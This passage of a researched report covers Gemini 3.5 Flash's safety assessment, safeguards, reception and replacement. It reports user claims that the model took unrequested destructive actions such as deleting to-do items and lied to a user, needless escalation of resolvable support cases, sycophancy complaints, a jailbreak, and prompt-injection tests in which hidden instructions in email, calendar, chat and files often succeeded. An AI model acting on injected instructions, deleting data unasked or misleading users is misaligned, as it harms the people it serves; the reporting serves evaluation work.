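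The card does not give the thresholds, the number of testers or attempts, or any examples of failures. The testers were separate from the developers but worked for Google, and their conclusion does not rule out less serious problems.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google has a separate process for the most severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as the point at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm without added safeguards. A model would reach the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks if it gave people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It would reach one of the two CCLs for AI research if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

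An alert threshold lies slightly below each CCL. If a model crosses the threshold, a later model might reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment. The gap lets Google assume that a model released soon after one that stayed below the threshold will not reach the CCL.

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Before widely releasing a model that reaches a critical capability level (CCL), Google must produce a safety case, a documented argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

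### What Google found in Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's conclusions about 3.5 Flash depended on its February 2026 assessment of 3.1 Pro. Google ran most of the tests in that assessment in Deep Think, a mode that spends more computation on reasoning. Google DeepMind reports that 3.1 Pro reached no CCL.

| Domain | Main finding for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Gave accurate, usable information, but not enough new or complete detail on critical stages | No |
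| Cyber | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Changed beliefs more than a non-AI baseline, with an odds ratio of up to 3.6 | No |
| Machine learning research | Scored 1.27 on RE-Bench relative to humans, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Misalignment | Solved three hard tests of awareness of its own situation almost every time, but was inconsistent on others | No |

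RE-Bench consists of machine learning research tasks. In one, 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The model's average score across all the tasks was still below the alert threshold.

For more detail, the 3.1 Pro card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which describes tests of an earlier model. In the CBRN tests, experts tried to get help with each stage of an attack and compared the answers with what they could find on the web. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with chemical or biological training but was of little use to others. In the cyber tests, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set.

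In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the 3.1 Pro card "thin" and complained that it only summarized the frontier safety tests. That criticism applies even more to 3.5 Flash, whose card refers readers back to the 3.1 Pro card.

### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash

Google's argument had three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model at the time, had not reached any CCL.
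2. Gemini 3.5 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance relevant to these risks.
3. Gemini 3.5 Flash was therefore unlikely to reach any CCL.

Google made an exception for cyber because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold. It ran additional tests on 3.5 Flash and found that the model remained below the critical capability level (CCL), but it published no scores.

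Google DeepMind had relied on Gemini 3 Pro's results for Gemini 3 Flash because 3 Flash was less capable overall. It could not easily make the same argument for 3.5 Flash, which beat 3.1 Pro on most of Google's own benchmarks. Its argument for 3.5 Flash therefore depended on the claim that the improvements were not in dangerous areas.

### Was the comparison good enough?

The safety buffer between the alert threshold and the critical capability level (CCL) is a good reason to accept Google's conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the alert threshold in every domain except cyber, which Google tested again. To reach a CCL in any other domain, 3.5 Flash would have had to cross the whole buffer in three months.

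CBRN risk also depends heavily on scientific knowledge, where 3.5 Flash had not improved on 3.1 Pro. It scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and recalled fewer facts in outside tests. Google had tested 3.1 Pro mostly in Deep Think, so those tests probably covered more reasoning ability than 3.5 Flash would use on an ordinary request.

The main objection is that the model's large gains on agentic tasks could matter for cyberattacks and AI research, which both require many dependent steps. In July, Google DeepMind reported that 3.5 Flash scored 49.7% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, 3.5 Flash scored 37% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%.

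These results make the second step hard to accept without more explanation. Google may have decided that the gains were too small to matter for a CCL as demanding as automating a research team's work. But it did not say which tests it used to compare the models or how large an increase it would have considered material.

In April, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) to its framework to cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) links to this version of the framework but does not mention TCLs. The comparison with 3.1 Pro does not cover them either, because Google finished assessing that model before it introduced them.

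Google's later test of a stronger Flash model supports its conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a direct assessment, published in August, in which that model reached no TCL or CCL. It could complete individual coding tasks but could not combine them into a full research project without human help. Since 3.5 Flash is less capable, it very likely stayed below every level too.

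However, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the CBRN alert threshold, which 3.1 Pro had not. Some experts got accurate, usable information from it for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google had also relied on 3.1 Pro's results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so outsiders cannot tell which of the three Flash releases first crossed the threshold. It may well have been 3.7, which scored higher on biology tests than 3.6. Direct CBRN tests of 3.5 Flash would have shown whether it had already crossed the threshold, and they would have been worth running because Google was about to make it the default model in the Gemini app and AI Mode.

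### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

On 21 July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version trained further to find, confirm and patch software security flaws. Because the same skills can help attackers, Google planned to offer it only to governments and trusted partners, through its code-security agent CodeMender. Popa and Flynn (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that it found 55 confirmed issues in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. In another test, it found serious flaws in Google's own systems within two hours and wrote a fully reliable exploit that bypassed standard protections. Popa and Flynn do not say whether this version reached the cyber CCL. The V8 result shows that the ordinary model, which anyone could use, was also good at finding flaws, though finding a flaw is only one part of a high-impact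 attack.

### The claim of stronger safeguards

Google said at launch that it had strengthened its cyber and CBRN safeguards through measures including new safety training and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computation. According to Google, these tools helped check the model's reasoning before it responded.

Such a check could, in principle, catch a dangerous response that looks harmless at first. But Google did not say what the tools checked for, how often they flagged a problem or whether they blocked responses automatically. It also gave no figures for how often the model refused requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, before or after the change.

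The model card does not give these details. For risks and safeguards, it refers readers to the February card for 3.1 Pro, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. Both cards predate the improvements Google announced in May.

Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.5 Flash looks good for how fast it is* that Pliny, who is known for breaking models' safeguards, had a jailbreak for 3.5 Flash within days of its release. The jailbreak shows that a skilled person could get around the safeguards, but not how difficult it was or whether earlier safeguards were weaker. In July, Google said it had strengthened the safeguards again for 3.6 Flash to make it more resistant to jailbreaks.

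### Outside evidence on honesty, caution and prompt injection

In the same post, Mowshowitz calls 3.5 Flash "catastrophically bad" on You're Absolutely Right, a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users when they are wrong, but he gives no score. Gemini 3 Flash did fairly well on a different test, *The Granularity Gap* (2026), with a sycophancy score of 2.64 compared with 4.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. 3.5 Flash may be more sycophantic than 3 Flash, but results from two different benchmarks can't show that.

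Mowshowitz also collected complaints from users. Caleb Withers found that in Antigravity the model made overconfident assumptions and then took unrequested destructive actions, such as deleting items from a to-do list. An OpenAI employee said the model often lied to him but suspected the harness was at fault. These reports don't establish how often such problems occur.

The model looked safer in a small test of customer support. Adelante's *gemini-3.5-flash for customer support agents* ranks the model among the safest on its leaderboard, although it failed two of 18 safety traps. With so few traps, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%. It was also somewhat too cautious, escalating 12% of the cases it could have resolved itself.

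Prompt injection is a particular danger for agents. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google based on 3.5 Flash. It used five tasks for each place where an attacker could hide instructions.

| Where the attack was hidden | Successful attacks | Success rate |
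|---|---|---|
| Files, six types | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| Email | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Calendar | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Chat | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The samples are small, and 3.5 Flash could have done better or worse. But attacks through email, calendars and chat succeeded in ten of 15 attempts against 3.6 Flash, even though Google had strengthened its safeguards against misuse. The risk was relevant to Gemini Spark, which could read a user's Gmail. Spark asked for approval before high-stakes actions, which would have limited the damage from some attacks if the user noticed something was wrong.

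## How was it received, and why was it replaced within five months?

Reviewers liked Gemini 3.5 Flash's speed, but developers complained that it wrote too much, and many users disliked its price or the new usage limits in the Gemini app. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash nine weeks after 3.5 Flash and said the new model dealt with the complaints about length. It then released two stronger Flash models by early September. On 8 October, Google withdrew 3.5 Flash from its developer API and began redirecting requests for it to 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model Google had promised for June, almost certainly never came out.

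### Measurements and first impressions

Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses, reported a measured gain of 12 points on document tasks. Box was not a neutral tester, because it sells AI features that run partly on Google's models.

Batra's hands-on review was mostly positive. Batra called the model a real upgrade over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for work that needs light reasoning, and planned to use it on the "high" setting for jobs that had gone to Gemini 3.1 Pro, returning to Pro if the results got worse.

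Batra complained mainly about the default thinking level. To write code that reads a grid in a spiral, the model used 1,241 reasoning tokens at "medium" and 2,192 at "high". At "minimal" it used none, and its code passed the same six tests.

Batra was also wrong to fault every model in the salary test for looking up all five employees when only three were engineers. The tool that listed the employees returned only their ID numbers, so a model had to open each record to find out who worked in engineering. Gemini 3.5 Flash made six calls, the fewest that could guarantee a correct answer.

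Batra's small tests are weak evidence of how the model performs on large projects. People who used it for longer work had worse experiences, such as the endless loop reported on Google's developer forum and the to-do items it deleted in Antigravity. These reports are also anecdotal, and the harness may have caused some of the problems.

Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked ninth for text on Arena, the broadest measure of opinion. That was a good result for a mid-tier model, and Mowshowitz similarly thought the model looked good for its speed.

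### Was it too wordy?

Google said in its release notes for Gemini 3.6 Flash that the new model resolved "developer feedback around output verbosity". That could mean wordiness in the answers people read or in the reasoning they don't see, since Google counts both as output.

Gemini 3.5 Flash used far more tokens per task than GPT-5.5, so the complaint about length was fair in that comparison. But it wrote only slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash, so some developers who upgraded from that model may have been complaining more about cost than length.

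According to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026), Google said 3.6 Flash used up to 17% fewer output tokens. A 17% cut would be a modest improvement, reducing Willison's pelican drawing from 14,403 tokens to about 12,000.

Gemini app users were angry about usage limits partly because they didn't know how large their allowance was, which a more efficient model would not have fixed.

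### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro?

At I/O in May, Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June. It had still not arrived by mid-July, and *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) attributed the delay partly to coding.

Android Authority, citing Bloomberg, reports that Google updated the model's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. It also reports that several parts of the company were building their own AI coding tools, preparing a release involved several layers of stakeholders, and employees competed for computing power. Google disputed that it was moving too slowly.

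In July, a user posted screenshots of Gemini 3.5 Pro on Arena. The model disappeared after 30 minutes, and the user had completed only one drawing test, according to *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

On 21 July, Google said that partners were testing 3.5 Pro and that it would release the model broadly once it was ready. It also said it had started pre-training Gemini 4. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

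In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) notes that Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded internal versions because they did not improve enough on Flash.

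That last detail suggests that the delay could have led to further delay. Google kept improving Flash while it worked on Pro, so a version of Pro that was clearly better than Flash in June might not have been by September. This is an inference, since the *Journal*'s account, as Shao gives it, doesn't specify which Flash model Google used for the comparison.

Google's developer release notes have no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro up to 13 October, when Google released Gemini 4 Argon and described it as its most capable model. Argon filled the place 3.5 Pro would have had. A week earlier, Mehta (2026) wrote in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that Argon might be Google's first advanced reasoning model since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

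The absence of Gemini 3.5 Pro affected how people saw Google's whole range. In a Google developer forum thread titled *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, one person complained of very little progress since Gemini 3 Pro. The complaint had some basis, since Epoch AI's combined measure put Gemini 3.5 Flash only two points above Gemini 3 Pro, which was six months older. But 3.5 Flash belonged to a cheaper tier, and its largest gains were in agentic work, which a person chatting with the model would hardly notice.

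### Four Flash models in 106 days

Google released 3.5 Flash on 19 May and its third successor on 2 September. The table gives each model's Intelligence Index score at the "high" setting. Artificial Analysis revised the index in August, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Score on version 4.1 | Score after the August revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 50 | 52 |
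| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 50 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | – | 56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | – | 59 |

The apparent rise from 50 to 59 overstates the progress. On the revised index, 3.8 Flash scored seven points higher than 3.5 Flash, and none of that gain came from 3.6 Flash.

Gemini 3.6 Flash was mainly a more efficient version of 3.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 72 points higher on a revised version of GDPval-AA, enough to win about 60% of comparisons between the two, and three points lower on Humanity's Last Exam.

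Google's own tests showed clearer improvement. InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) reports that scores rose from 78.4% to 83% on OSWorld and from 37% to 49% on the software test DeepSWE. The index score could stay the same despite these gains because the index covers many other kinds of work.

Gemini 3.7 Flash brought the largest single rise. In Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026), Google describes it as better at getting past obstacles, following instructions and asking users to clarify unclear requests. Asking for clarification would address the complaint that 3.5 Flash acted on overconfident assumptions, though Google did not present the change as a response to it.

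Gemini 3.8 Flash gained three more points, mostly on agentic tests. Its largest improvement, as measured by Artificial Analysis, was on the banking test, where it scored 45%, 12 points more than 3.7 Flash. At its "low" reasoning setting, 3.8 Flash scored 52 overall, the same as 3.5 Flash at "high". Within four months, Google could therefore offer similar overall ability with much less reasoning.

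Google's rivals were improving quickly too. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked between fifth and eighth on the index in its first weeks. Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly better, yet Shao reports that it ranked tenth in September, the highest of any Google model.

### Google's stated reasons and the likely ones

Google explained why it released the newer models but said little about why it withdrew 3.5 Flash. It said 3.6 Flash was cheaper, used fewer tokens and was better at coding and planning. According to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026), Google also said it had built the model on feedback from customers and developers. In its deprecation notice of 8 October, Google said only that 3.6 Flash had replaced 3.5 Flash.

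A shortage of computing power is a likely reason for the withdrawal. A company that serves several similar models has to keep chips ready for each. Shao reports that Google's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, and that Google said its computing supply was constrained.

On 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, explaining that this would help it maintain enough capacity. It did not say the same about 3.5 Flash, but it faced the same capacity pressure three weeks later.

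There was also little reason to keep the model, because Gemini 3.6 Flash matched its overall score, finished sooner and cost less. Few developers would have chosen 3.5 Flash for a new project. Those with a reason to want it were mainly people who had already tested their software with it.

According to people cited by the *Journal*, Google could replace the model quickly because Flash models take less computing power to modify than Pro models, which let several research teams try different approaches at once. Customers were also using Flash heavily, which gave Google a commercial reason to keep improving it.

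Google also said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped evaluate and refine the models underlying 3.8 Flash. Shao points out that this was a more direct claim than Google had made for earlier Flash releases. The loops may help explain how 3.8 Flash followed 3.7 within three weeks, but Google's statement is not evidence that such loops produced 3.6 Flash.

### What rerouting means

Google's deprecation of Gemini 3.5 Flash took effect immediately. Developers could no longer select the model in AI Studio, and any API request for gemini-3.5-flash went to Gemini 3.6 Flash. "Deprecated" usually means that a company discourages the use of a product and plans to remove it later, and Google often uses the word that way. When it deprecated one of its image models on 6 October, for example, it announced no shutdown date.

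Some reports put the deprecation much earlier. On 21 July, Ars Technica's *Google announces Gemini 3.6 Flash and cybersecurity AI* (2026) described 3.5 Flash as already deprecated, and InternetUA reported two days later that Google had officially retired it. Both reports probably refer to its replacement in the Gemini app or Google's plans for it, because Google still listed a developer price in August and dates the API change to 8 October.

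After a shutdown, requests fail and the software that sent them may stop working. Rerouting avoids this, but a developer may not notice the change. Suppose a company had tested 3.5 Flash on a thousand invoices and approved it for paying suppliers. Since 8 October, its software has used a model that the company may never have tested. The new model is probably as good or better on average, but it could still make mistakes on invoices that the old one read correctly.

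Google's release notes first mention the deprecation on the day it happened, although Google may have given notice elsewhere. By contrast, Google had announced in February that it would shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June, more than three months ahead. On the day of that shutdown, it suggested gemini-3.5-flash as a replacement. Developers who took this advice faced another change of model about four months later.

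On 21 July, Google deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k, the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its next token. Developers whose software relied on low randomness for consistent answers had to retest it, whichever Flash model they moved to.

The problem is worse for researchers, because anyone who repeats an experiment by requesting gemini-3.5-flash from the API now tests a different model. On CLASHarness, for example, 3.6 Flash passed about six times as many tasks as 3.5 Flash. Someone who reran the 3.5 Flash test today could get the higher score and wrongly conclude that the original result was wrong.

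The same case shows how to detect rerouting. If two model names lead to the same model, their scores should differ only by chance. The gap on CLASHarness is far too large to be chance, so the researchers must have tested the real 3.5 Flash, presumably before 8 October. Readers would not have to infer this if papers gave their test dates.

The notice covers only the Gemini API. Google Cloud runs a separate service for businesses with its own retirement dates, and it listed 19 November 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A model can therefore be retired from one service while the other still offers it, so businesses that used 3.5 Flash through Google Cloud needed to check that service's schedule rather than the API's.

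### Which models became the defaults?

Gemini 3.5 Flash was replaced in the Gemini app long before it left the API. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini Flash prices* (2026) reports that Google released the model's successor to all users of the app on 21 July, but two days later InternetUA reported that the replacement was just beginning in the web version. So 3.5 Flash was the app's default for about nine weeks.

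Gemini 3.5 Flash probably stopped being AI Mode's default between 21 July and 13 November. In July, Google said it was bringing 3.5 Flash-Lite to Search, but PPC Land notes that Google did not specify which parts of Search or which countries. InternetUA mentions only AI Overviews. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Search was using Gemini 4 Hydrogen by 13 November.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
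|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash begins to replace 3.5 Flash in the Gemini app |
| 9 October | Free users of the app can no longer choose a model |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon reaches AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the app |
| Early November | Gemini 4 Carbon reaches subscribers in AI Mode |
| 12 November | Google announces Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 3 December | Gemini 4 Neon reported in AI Mode for Pro and Ultra subscribers |

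The October change left free users with only Flash-Lite, the smallest tier. Moon (2026) reported in *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9* that they were losing both Flash and Pro models. Mehta adds that AI Plus subscribers lost Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Pro and Ultra subscribers kept their existing access.

Some reports said free users received 3.5 Flash-Lite, but Mehta named the older 3.1 Flash-Lite. The newer model is more likely, because Google's *Gemini Drop July 2026* (2026) had already announced it for the app. 3.5 Flash-Lite is a different model from 3.5 Flash and considerably weaker. On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, 3.5 Flash scored 50, 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 36, and 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 25. Either way, free users in October had a less capable model than the one Google had given them in May.

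Free users also could not see exactly which model they were using. *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026) reports that the free plan's menu offered only "Auto". Google can change the model behind that label without changing the menu, so the free plan no longer has a named default. In the same update, Google began letting everyone choose how much effort the model makes.

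Paying subscribers got more choice. Google gave them access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, four days after the free plan lost Flash (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Schwartz's *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (2026) describes Neon as an extra option in AI Mode for Pro and Ultra subscribers, alongside Hydrogen.

Hydrogen is therefore probably now the standard model in AI Mode and the closest successor to 3.5 Flash there. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls it a "daily driver" for agentic workflows, and Google describes it as fast, cost-efficient and suited to everyday tasks. Google had promoted its Flash models in much the same way.
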